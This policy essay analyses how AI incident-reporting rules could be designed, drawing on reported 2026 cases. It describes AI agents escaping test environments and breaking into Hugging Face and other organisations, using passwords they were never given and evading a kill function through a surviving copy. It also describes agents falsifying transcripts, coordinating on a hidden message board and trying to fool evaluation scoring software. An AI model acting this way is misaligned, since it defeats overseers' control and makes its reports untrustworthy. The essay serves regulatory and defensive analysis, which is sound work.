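Reaching the right person can be hard. Anthropic could not at first reach one of the organisations its models had broken into, and an unexpected message can land in spam, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police did. A stranger who phones a supplier to say that an AI agent has stolen a password, and that it should be changed immediately, also sounds like a fraudster. The authority could help with both problems by issuing a case number that the supplier can check on an official website, and by passing on the warning if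 the company finds nobody to talk to. National cybersecurity response teams already do something similar when their scans find weaknesses in other people's systems.

The first notice can be worded plainly. In September, CISA and the FBI published advice on how organisations should communicate during outages, and the headline of Alger (2026), *Avoid “PR Spin” in IT/OT Outages, CISA Advises*, summarises it. A paragraph about how seriously the company takes security does not help a supplier find out which records are wrong.

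The company that runs an agent should also tell the model's developer, because the developer can reach other companies that use the model. The responsibilities of developers, deployers and users are still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, lists clarifying them as future work. One precedent is CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, which require US federal civilian agencies to notify CISA of incidents involving their information even if a contractor manages the systems. A similar rule for AI would make the company that runs the agent responsible for the first notice, whoever built the model.

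### Automatic notices

Software could fill in much of the form. Logs can supply the system's name and version, the time of each action, the accounts and addresses the agent used, and whether the agent is still running. A staff rota can supply the contact. If the company has automated the agent's shutdown, the logs will also show what the company has done so far.

A person usually has to supply the remaining answers. A log may show that an agent logged in to an address without showing who owns it or whether the owner had agreed. It won't show what happened to the supplier's business afterwards. Microsoft says in its guidance on responding to AI incidents that standard security monitoring does not pick up odd patterns in a model's output or unexpected behaviour after an update, and that privacy settings leave investigators with fewer records. Logs are therefore more useful for a notice about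 a break-in than for one about a chatbot that has begun to give bad medical advice.

An automatic notice could have made a large difference in the invoice case, where nobody understood the 09:00 alert for six hours. Suppose the monitoring tool had drafted a notice when it raised the alert, and had sent it marked "unreviewed" if nobody opened the draft within two hours. By 11:00 the authority and the supplier would have known that the company's invoice agent had been sending unusual traffic to the supplier since 02:00. They would not have known why, but the supplier could have blocked the connection four and a half hours before the engineer shut down the agent.

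The obvious danger is that the authority will receive too many notices. In the earlier example of a company whose automated screen flagged 58 alerts a month, about 15% of the flags were real. If 50 such companies sent every flag, the authority would get about 2,900 notices a month, of which some 450 would concern reportable incidents. Real incidents could also produce many notices. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. A fault in a widely used model could also make every company that runs it send a notice within the same few minutes.

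If each notice gives the model's version and the type of event in a standard format, the authority's software can group the duplicates. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that companies merge and rank their own alerts, provided that outsiders can audit the rules and that no rule hides a severe alert. Choosing a rare trigger is probably the best protection against too many notices. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies define in advance how they will respond to particular scenarios and automate the enforcement. A company could tie the notice to that enforcement, so that it goes out when the software forcibly stops an agent rather than each time a monitor detects something odd.

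A harder problem is that the information in an automatic notice may come from an AI system. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that AI companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests. There is too much data for people to read. Johnson notes that the federal guidelines caution against depending on AI alone for this monitoring. If the monitor misses an incident, no notice goes out, and the authority can't tell whether an incident occurred.

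The agent's own account is even weaker evidence. Some agents falsified transcripts in the July break-in, and a notice based on those transcripts would have been wrong, even though it was prompt and complete. Even an agent that isn't hiding anything may give a plausible explanation of its behaviour that has little to do with the actual cause.

The status column is a partial remedy. Software should mark an answer as "known" only if it comes from a record that the agent could not alter, such as the log of a network gateway or of the supplier's login page. It should mark anything based on the agent's description, or on another model's summary of that description, as "estimated" and note which system wrote it. An engineer can change the status after reading the original records. This does not help if the agent has also gained control of the logging system, so companies should keep at least one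 copy of the logs on a machine that no agent can reach.

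## Designing follow-up reports

In its first notice about the invoice agent, the company marked several answers "estimated" or "unknown". Information about who is in danger can change within hours, while the cause may take weeks to find, so a single interval between follow-up reports rarely suits both.

### Fixed dates and new facts

Existing rules mostly set the dates of follow-up reports in advance. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, requires updates every four weeks. Fixed dates are easy to enforce, because an authority can see immediately when a report is missing. But a fact that emerges at a random moment goes unreported for half the interval on average, or two weeks under a four-week schedule.

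A rule can instead require an update when a specified event occurs. Suppose the company reads the agent's older logs on Tuesday and finds that the agent also logged in to a second supplier's system on Saturday night. That supplier may be working from altered records and needs to know now. But if the rule required updates only after such events, outsiders could not tell why the company had sent none. It might have found nothing new, stopped looking or decided that a discovery did not require an update.

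Discovering that containment has failed should itself trigger a follow-up report. On 28 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated the main model behind the break-in at Hugging Face. The next day, it found a version still running. OpenAI did not mention this in the dated updates on its disclosure page, and disclosed it only in the technical report it published on 26 August, four weeks later.

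A mixed schedule might look like this:

| What prompts the report | When it is due | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| The company finds a new affected party | Within 24 hours | The second supplier, found on Tuesday |
| Containment fails, or the harm resumes | Within 24 hours | A copy of the agent is still running on a backup server |
| The account of the cause changes | Within 72 hours | On Thursday, an engineer finds hidden instructions in an invoice |
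| The company wants to restart the system | Before the restart | The agent goes back to work with no access to passwords |
| The calendar | Weekly for a month, then every four weeks | "No change" is an acceptable answer |
| The final report | 60 days after the first notice | Cause, losses and proof that the fix works |

If several of these events happen on one day, one update can cover them all. The final deadline runs from the first notice rather than from resolution because the company decides when an incident is resolved. When an investigation takes longer than 60 days, the company should still file on time, list the open questions and give a date for answering each.

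### What the reports should contain

An intermediate report and a final report can use the same six headings, with a higher standard of proof for the final one.

| Heading | Intermediate report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Events known so far, with the gaps marked | Full reconstruction, including alerts that staff missed or dismissed |
| Cause | Competing explanations and the evidence for each | The best-supported explanation and whatever it fails to explain |
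| Extent of harm | Known affected parties, and whether the company has told them | Confirmed harm, and how the company searched for more |
| Corrective action | Steps taken, and dates for the rest | Test results showing that the steps work |
| Conditions for resuming | What is switched off, and who may switch it on | Who approved each restart, and on what evidence |
| Corrections | Every answer that has changed | The complete list since the first notice |

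People outside the company will use most of the information in a follow-up report. Hoefer points out that evaluators can use it to test for behaviour that has actually occurred, and insurers can use it to learn which controls reduce risk.

Even a final report needs to define the terms in its timeline. The introduction to OpenAI's technical report dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but the report's timeline shows that responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 on 19 July.

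The conditions for resuming deserve the most scrutiny, and a company usually wants to resume long before its final report is due. After agents took over OpenAI's software store, the company rebuilt it, removed a shared credential and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. On 6 July, three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt store failed. Hacking tests resumed the next day, and just after midnight agents got out again and went on to exploit a separate weakness that nobody had known about. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about without establishing that its agents could not find others. A restart report should therefore describe how the company attacked its own containment, preferably with an agent as capable as the one that escaped.

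NIST, NSA and CISA recommend stronger controls before a restart, and OpenAI itself now favours going further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) on their most advanced models.

### Versions, corrections and concealment

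Every report on an incident should carry the same incident number and its own version number. A correction should show the old answer, the new one, the time of the change and the reason. For the invoice agent, version 2 might change "affected parties" from "one supplier" to "two suppliers", with the note "found in Saturday's logs".

Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends companies that revise their accounts: "The failure would be changing the claims silently." OpenAI mostly revised its account openly, adding dated updates above the original text. But an earlier copy of the page included an undated promise to publish a technical report "in the coming weeks" (OpenAI, 2026), which is missing from a later copy. The removal was harmless because the report had come out by then, but it shows why the authority should store every version itself rather than rely on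 a company's website.

Incidents also merge and split. OpenAI and Hugging Face would have had separate numbers until 20 July, when they discovered they were investigating the same break-in. Conversely, Dubach notes that OpenAI later described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular as separate. The authority must therefore be able to link two numbers as "same incident" or "related", and to record that somebody has ruled out a connection.

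None of this works if companies expect a fine for every mistake, because they will answer "unknown" to everything. A rule could waive penalties for a wrong answer on three conditions:

- the company had a reasonable basis for the answer and was honest about how sure it was
- it corrected the answer within 72 hours of learning that it was wrong
- it kept the old version and the evidence behind both

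The waiver would cover only the mistake in the report. The company would still be liable for the break-in, for statements it knew to be false and for destroying records.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggests protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. This might produce franker reports, but the protection would need careful wording so that a company couldn't shield itself from a lawsuit over an incident simply by reporting it.

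Suppose the engineer tells the incident manager about the second supplier on Tuesday at 11:00. The company faces no penalty if it corrects its report on Wednesday. If the next weekly update still lists one supplier, the engineer's message is evidence of concealment. But a company that never opens Saturday's logs has concealed nothing, so follow-up reports also need a duty to search, which specifies the records a company must check before calling its list of affected parties complete.

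### Preserving the evidence

That message and the logs are useful only if they still exist. A company that deletes agents' logs after 30 days would have nothing left to analyse when a 60-day report fell due. Late detection makes this worse. Logs kept for 90 days would have covered Anthropic's false police tip, but not the break-in that Anthropic took at least six months to detect.

Two duties are therefore necessary. The first is a minimum period, perhaps a year, for keeping the records of any agent that can act outside a closed environment. The second is a hold, which stops all deletion of related material as soon as an alert points to an agent. The hold should not wait for classification, because a company can release it an hour later if the alert was false. It should cover:

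- the agent's full transcript, including its reasoning and every command it ran
- logs from systems that the agent could not alter
- the exact version of the model, with its instructions, settings and safeguards
- copies of affected machines, made before anyone wipes them
- messages between agents, and between the staff who dealt with the incident

Transcripts take up little storage space. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside review of the break-in at Hugging Face, drew on about 1,300 transcripts. If each were ten million tokens (word fragments) long, at about four characters per token, the whole set would take up 52 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Copies of machines and models take far more space. Customers' conversations raise a privacy problem that test transcripts don't, so a drafter may want to set a shorter minimum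 retention period for them.

Cleaning up after an incident can destroy evidence. On 5 July, OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised software store before rebuilding it. After the 19 July alert, it reinstalled the worker machines it knew agents had compromised, which erased any data nobody had copied.

Even well-preserved AI evidence is hard to use. METR's reviewers, who included a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because workspace resets had erased it. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the timing. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified commands, though all the ones the reviewers found were small experiments. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the systems that held it.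 The reviewers thought agents were unlikely to have altered the board, but couldn't rule it out.

Nor can investigators simply run the agent again and watch. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and the websites and other agents it dealt with will have changed since. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in 100 reruns is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

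If a behaviour occurs in about 1 in 1,000 runs, investigators would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A failed attempt to reproduce an incident is therefore weak evidence that the company has fixed the problem.

Reruns are still useful because they let investigators change one condition at a time. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. But containment can prevent reruns. OpenAI encrypted the main model and cut off its own researchers' access, so METR could not run it either. That caution is understandable because the model had just broken out of its test environment. A rule could require developers to keep a sealed copy that investigators may run on isolated machines.

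The volume of material is another obstacle. The reviewers used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the transcripts, although Sol had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the reviewers missed for some time, and the reviewers could not rule out that Sol had misled them. A final report should therefore state which findings a person has checked against the original records. It should also estimate how complete those records are. METR did this by looking for the agent that wrote each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It concluded that its records included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

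NIST still lists evidence collection among its areas for future work, so a drafter has no federal standard for AI evidence to copy.

### OpenAI's reports from July to September 2026

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that no law required OpenAI to publish as much as it did about Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosures are the fullest public example of follow-up reporting on an AI incident. They began on 21 July with one that the company labelled preliminary (OpenAI, 2026).

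| Date | Days since disclosure | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 0 | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release" model |
| 28 July | 7 | The second model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release; agents had also used four accounts on four other services |
| 29 July | 8 | OpenAI names its outside advisers and reviewers |
| 5 August | 15 | A conference talk reveals the agents' secret message board |
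| 26 August | 36 | OpenAI's technical report and METR's review |
| 16 September | 57 | A reporting framework, with reports on six other cases |

The 28 July update added affected parties and corrected the description of a model within a week, as an event-triggered report should. The missed warnings took longer to come out in full. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert, but the post did not mention the 27 June alert or the 5 July security incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these earlier warnings once the technical report was out.

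OpenAI's explanation of the break-in also changed. OpenAI first understood it mainly as a security issue, according to its running page of updates, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. By August, OpenAI was also describing it as an alignment failure, meaning that the models had pursued their task in ways nobody wanted. This change could affect which office a regulator should assign to the case.

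The agents' motive turned out to be different from what was first reported. OpenAI's July post said they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and Fortune (2026) was still reporting this on 29 July. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up their message board. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that software. A company that relied on the July account might have hidden the answers better and considered the problem solved.

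METR's reviewers needed time to understand the incident correctly. They started with about 285 transcripts over two days in late July. On their third visit, in mid-August, they received a fuller set of 1,196 from OpenAI. One reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" as a result, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). A final report due in early August would have contained an account that the reviewers were about to revise.

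OpenAI also set tight limits on the review. Three reviewers had six days at its offices to answer seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The review covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and most of the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the company's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes. The reviewers had to request data and could not search for it themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the scope and terms of the review, and it allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid deterring other companies from inviting reviewers.

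Jackson and Ford object that the company under investigation chose its investigators and decided what they could see. The reviewers were independent enough to overturn OpenAI's account of the motive. But no outsider examined why responders let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know. OpenAI was still reviewing that part of its response when it published the technical report.

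OpenAI's report itself also had gaps. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that the report omitted the prompt the agents received and contained no code, whereas Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its systems. Platformer called OpenAI's discussion of the takeover of its own systems "minimal", although the report covers it in a short section and about ten timeline entries.

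On 5 September OpenAI confirmed another incident, involving a German wiki, and promised a disclosure framework within weeks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Eleven days later it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on behaviour it had seen over the previous six months. Some of these cases may have gone publicly unreported for months while OpenAI was issuing its updates on Hugging Face. OpenAI was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

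## Keeping reports from slowing the response

Companies often object that preparing first notices, updates and final reports takes time away from the people trying to stop the incident. The objection is reasonable, but there is little evidence for or against it. Nobody appears to have compared how long companies take to contain incidents under short and long deadlines.

### How long a report takes

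The available figures on how long reports take are mostly official forecasts. When US banking regulators wrote their 36-hour rule, they estimated that a notice would take a bank up to three hours of staff time. That included coordinating inside the bank and consulting its service provider, so writing the notice would take less.

CISA expects CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, to produce 210,525 reports over 11 years and cost industry $1.4 billion, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That averages about $6,650 a report, but it overstates the cost of writing one because organisations would also have to learn the rule and preserve records, as CRN's *CISA* explains. All 316,244 organisations under the draft rule would have to learn it, including those that never have an incident.

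Industry surveys have produced more alarming numbers. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, told Congress in 2024 that chief information security officers spend 30–50% of their time on regulatory compliance. That figure covers everything regulators ask for, including audits and examinations, so we can infer little from it about what happens during an incident.

Whether a report slows containment depends mostly on who writes it. Suppose an agent has broken into eight companies and the number doubles every three hours. If the only engineer who can stop it spends three hours writing a notice first, the agent will break into eight more. If a colleague writes the notice and the engineer spends only ten minutes answering questions, the delay will lead to about 0.3 extra break-ins on average.

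A large AI developer can assign different people to the response and the report. A small company that runs somebody else's agent may have only one person who can do either. CRN reports that 310,855 of the organisations under CISA's draft, or 98%, count as small. A phone call should be enough for small companies, with an official filling in the form. The 36-hour rule already accepts reports by phone.

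### Writing and legal review

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI found the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal in mid-August and emailed Australia about it almost four weeks later, on 10 September. The email was only five paragraphs long and wouldn't have taken long to write. OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish its investigation first.

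Public accounts rarely show how much of such a delay comes from lawyers, and there seem to be no good general figures on legal review. Delays from legal review need a different remedy from delays in writing, because a shorter form saves the writer time but doesn't stop a lawyer from worrying about the legal risk of a single sentence.

Companies can do most of the legal work before an incident by having lawyers approve the form and some standard wording. During an incident, a lawyer might get one hour to object, after which the company sends the notice anyway. An hour is enough to review a form that covers only what people observed, not the cause.

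Legal review usually delays the report more than the containment, because lawyers and engineers do different jobs. But it can slow containment if engineers need legal approval before messaging one another, or if a manager wants legal advice before shutting anything down.

### Stopping the system first

The main remedy is to let people stop a system without deciding anything about reporting. In the invoice case, the engineer shut down the agent at 15:30, two and a half hours before the incident manager classified the event. A rule should protect shutting down first by stating that a shutdown is neither an admission nor evidence that the event was reportable. Otherwise, a cautious company has a reason to delay the shutdown.

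The EU AI Act may also make a company hesitate to shut down its system. Article 73 limits how a company may alter a system before telling the authorities. Those limits concern investigations and shouldn't prevent a shutdown, but an engineer handling an incident at 03:00 is unlikely to interpret them correctly. Drafters could state that a company may stop its system at any time and must keep the logs.

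Some failures move too fast for even a willing engineer to stop. Stock markets have already faced this problem. During the Flash Crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The market-wide circuit breakers then in place never tripped because prices had not fallen far enough. Regulators and exchanges have since tightened those limits and added others.

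| Market mechanism | What sets it off | What happens | Rough equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order limits | An order exceeds a broker's preset limit on size, price or credit | Software rejects it before it reaches the exchange | A gateway blocks payments above a limit, or logins to systems that nobody has approved |
| Limit up–limit down | A US share stays stuck for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies | Trading in that share pauses for five minutes | The operator's software pauses one agent that is behaving oddly |
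| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | The first two falls each pause trading for 15 minutes, unless it is nearly closing time; the third ends trading for the day | The developer stops every agent that runs on a model |
| Kill function | A person or program at a trading firm triggers it | The firm cancels all its unexecuted orders at once | The operator ends an agent's processes and revokes its passwords |

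Since 2018, EU law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function. The US rule on order limits took effect in 2011, and Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC charged with breaking it.

These mechanisms have a mixed record. US circuit breakers paused the whole market on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time, though nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them. On 24 August 2015, limit up–limit down paused individual securities almost 1,300 times. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which are hard to price when the shares they hold have stopped trading. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and dropped it after four trading days, partly because investors seemed to rush to sell before the next halt.

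AI agents could also learn to work around a limit. An agent that knows the software will pause it after 100 outside connections an hour could make 99. A ban on one kind of action, such as using a password that nobody issued to the agent, is harder to get around in this way than a limit on volume.

The comparison with markets is weaker in other ways. An exchange sees every trade on its own system and can watch one number, the price. No single number shows whether an agent is misbehaving, and an agent may act on hundreds of systems that its operator doesn't control. A trading firm can cancel an unfilled order, but an operator can only ask the owner of a stolen password to change it. A kill function also can stop only the copies that somebody knows about, and OpenAI missed one in July.

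Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. An agent that halts halfway through updating patient records may leave them worse than either the old version or the new one. The first automatic step should therefore usually be to block the agent's outside actions while leaving its memory and files intact, which also preserves evidence. A person can then decide whether to shut it down completely.

A gateway with a list of approved logins would have stopped the invoice agent from using the supplier's password at 02:00. The company would have had a near miss, with some unmatched invoices in the morning and plenty of time to write the report. A false alarm would also have left only those few invoices unmatched, so the company could have set the block to be quite sensitive.

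### One incident, several forms

Some of the reporting burden comes from giving different authorities the same information. In 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents across 22 agencies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* reports that a panel held by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, again heard complaints about duplicate reporting in 2026. One incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

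CIRCIA is supposed to help reduce duplicate reporting. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. The draft rule would excuse an organisation that already files a substantially similar report with another agency. But Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies* points out that the exemption applies only if that agency has signed an information-sharing agreement with CISA, so without one a company could still have to file twice.

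On 9 November, CISA launched a more detailed form for voluntary and federal reports. Mascellino notes that CISA did not say in its announcement whether companies would use the same form under CIRCIA. Many commenters on the draft rule had asked for a lighter burden and closer alignment with other federal rules.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single reporting portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An organisation would file one report, and the portal would pass it to the authorities responsible under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and two other laws. The proposal is not yet law. The Commission's draft gave ENISA about 18 months to open the portal once the law is in force, so 2028 is a realistic date if talks go well.

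The portal would save typing, but it would not merge the thresholds or the deadlines. A bank could still owe a first notice within four hours of classification under one law and within 72 hours of awareness under another. The portal would also hold details of companies' unrepaired weaknesses, which would make it an obvious target for attackers. An outage could block reports under five laws at once. The Commission's proposal left out incident reports under the AI Act, so an AI developer with a data breach would also have to report elsewhere.

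FIRE, the Financial Stability Board's reporting format, takes the opposite approach by standardising the questions and leaving each authority to collect the answers in its own way. It has been ready since April 2025, but adoption is voluntary and an authority can choose to use only parts of it. This makes it easier to adopt but less useful, because authorities that pick different optional items still have different forms. FIRE also doesn't harmonise deadlines. An AI authority would have to add questions, such as which version of a model an agent was running.

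A cheaper option than a portal is for each authority to accept, as the first notice, a copy of the one the company has already sent to another authority. If gathering the facts takes two hours and each form takes one, a company that owes five reports would spend seven hours in total if it had to fill out separate forms, but about three if it could send the same form to every authority. The authorities would have to work with some unfamiliar layouts for a few days, until the follow-up reports arrived.

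### What a report can cost the company

As Hoefer observes, a company that describes its failures candidly may help people who want to sue or fine it. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents that included material on safety incidents. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies over hacks by their AI agents.

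The legal risk is uncertain. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the federal anti-hacking law, the FTC's powers or new legislation. Fischer and Presta think the anti-hacking law fits badly because it requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. A lawyer who can't tell a company how large the risk is will tend to advise it to write as little as possible.

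In mid-October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the Trump administration as having embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A month later, the administration appeared to change course. According to Emergent, the White House's task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials reportedly thought that existing enforcement standards might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

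The move may be narrower than that. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of the same meeting, describes only a discussion of options to protect critical infrastructure providers that report attacks and weaknesses. The task force also discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, but the account mentions no legal protection for developers that do so. This narrower account is safer to rely on because Reuters used an official statement, while Emergent is a software company's blog. Under either account, the limits would apply only to penalties from federal agencies, since a task force cannot stop a victim or a state from suing.

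The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they monitor and share information about digital threats, was due to expire in December 2026, according to The Express Tribune. If it lapses, companies could lose this protection while the new one is still under discussion.

Other protections differ mainly in whom they keep the report from:

- New York's RAISE Act exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. A journalist can't request the report, but the state can still act on it, and a court can still order the company to hand over its own records.
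- India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 propose a national incident database to which organisations could report without fear of penalties. They are voluntary. India's six-hour rule for cyber incidents, by contrast, carries criminal penalties for organisations that ignore it.
- CIRCIA bars regulators from penalising a company solely on the basis of its report, and keeps the report out of court. It does not protect records that exist for other reasons, such as the engineers' logs.

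CIRCIA also makes protection depend on cooperation. Under the draft rule from CISA (2024), an organisation that seems not to have filed a required report first gets a request for information, and its answers have the same protection as a report. If it doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, the agency's director can issue a subpoena. Subpoenaed answers don't have that protection and can go to prosecutors or regulators. An organisation therefore faces worse consequences the longer it stays silent, which is a good feature to copy. State and local governments are exempt from these enforcement steps.

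The argument for protection is essentially about incentives. If a company cares only about money, it will report an incident when

L < q × (L + F)

where L is what exposure would cost it, q is the chance that the incident would come out anyway, and F is the fine for not reporting. Rearranged, the fine has to exceed L × (1 − q) ÷ q.

| Situation, if exposure costs $10 million | Fine needed |
|---|---|
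| A 20% chance of discovery, no protection | $40 million |
| A 20% chance of discovery, and protection halves the cost for companies that report | $15 million |
| A 50% chance of discovery, no protection | $10 million |

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If an unreported incident had a 20% chance of being discovered, that fine would persuade a company that considered only money to report it only if exposure cost the company less than $250,000. Real companies also care about their reputation and doing the right thing, and Anthropic reported incidents that it could probably have kept quiet. But Fischer and Presta report that after Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

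The case against protection is that companies can use a report to avoid liability. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, makes a version of this argument in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*. It criticizes a Senate bill on telecommunications security that would limit technology companies' liability and the states' power to enforce the law against them. EPIC calls the bill dangerous at a time when AI systems are finding software weaknesses much faster than before. The same worry applies to AI developers. If reporting a break-in cancelled the penalty for poor containment, a company might find it cheaper to report than to build better containment, leaving the victim to pay for the damage.

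Much of this conflict disappears if the law protects the report but not the conduct it describes. A plaintiff could not quote the first notice in court, but could still obtain the logs and question the engineers. A regulator could not fine the company for an honest mistake in the notice, but could fine it for giving an agent uncontrolled access to other people's passwords. Companies would want more protection than this, and some lawyers will still hesitate because investigators can use a report to work out which logs to request.

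In the table, raising the chance of discovery has a larger effect than halving a company's losses from exposure, and it takes nothing away from victims. Outside audits, whistleblower protection and logs that companies can't alter would all make discovery more likely. Confidentiality rules should also let the authority warn others, because a report that nobody may pass on protects only the company.

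### Who reads the notice

OpenAI sent its Australian notice to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that staff checked the inbox once a day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds out |
| 10 September | OpenAI sends the email |
| 11 September | Somebody at Services Australia reads it |
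| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI was slow and sent its notice to a poor address. But the government also took 12 days to ask its first question, and a one-hour reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay. If notices arrive at random times, one sent to an inbox that staff check daily waits 12 hours on average. Checking hourly would cut the average wait to 30 minutes without adding work for the people handling the incident.

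Round-the-clock cover is expensive for a small authority. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk continuously takes at least five full-time people, allowing for holidays and illness. If each of the 27 EU countries ran its own desk for AI incidents, they would need about 135 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on most nights. Sharing a night desk, or using a cybersecurity team that already works nights, makes more sense. California's emergency office runs a 24-hour warning centre, though its staff mostly deal with earthquakes, fires and chemical spills.

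Whoever receives the notice also needs to understand it. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies responsible for AI governance in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had mandates older than general-purpose AI. An official at a data protection authority may know how to handle a leaked customer list but not whom to call about an escaped AI agent.

CISA, the US agency with the most relevant experience, has been shrinking. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Trump administration cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that the agency was close to filling those jobs while it finished the CIRCIA rule. In October, Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*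 that CISA had no visible role in the new AI task force, although CISA co-wrote the federal guidelines on control incidents later that month.

CISA will need enough staff to handle the reports. Its forecast of 210,525 reports over 11 years averages 52 a day, and the real daily number would be higher because the forecast period began before the rule did. Cybersecurity Dive puts the expected cost to the federal government at $1.2 billion, or about $5,700 a report. That is nearly as much as the cost to industry, so receiving reports accounts for roughly half of the total cost even in the official forecast.

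Little is publicly known about the responses people get when they report incidents. There are no published figures, for example, on how often authorities meet NIS2's 24-hour target for replying to early warnings. An AI reporting law could require the authority to confirm receipt within an hour, name the official handling the case and publish its median reply time every year. It could also require occasional test calls at night to check whether someone answers.

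## Testing a design against real incidents

A drafter can test a reporting clock before adopting it by replaying incidents that have already happened. The method is to find the moment when the start event would have occurred, add the deadline, and compare the result with the next harm that somebody could still have prevented:

margin = next preventable harm − (start event + deadline + time the recipient needs to act)

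A notice with a negative margin may still be useful as evidence or for learning, but it comes too late to be a warning. A replay's timeline has to show what staff knew at each point as well as what had happened, because a company can't report what nobody there has noticed.

A reporting rule can't be tested against past incidents unless it states the event that starts the reporting period. The White House's demand for immediate disclosure, first reported by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, doesn't state one.

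### The break-in at Hugging Face

A rule could have started OpenAI's reporting clock at any of at least five moments. The table gives the deadline for a first notice in each case. Times are in UTC, and only the date is given where OpenAI has not published a time.

| Start event in 2026 | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
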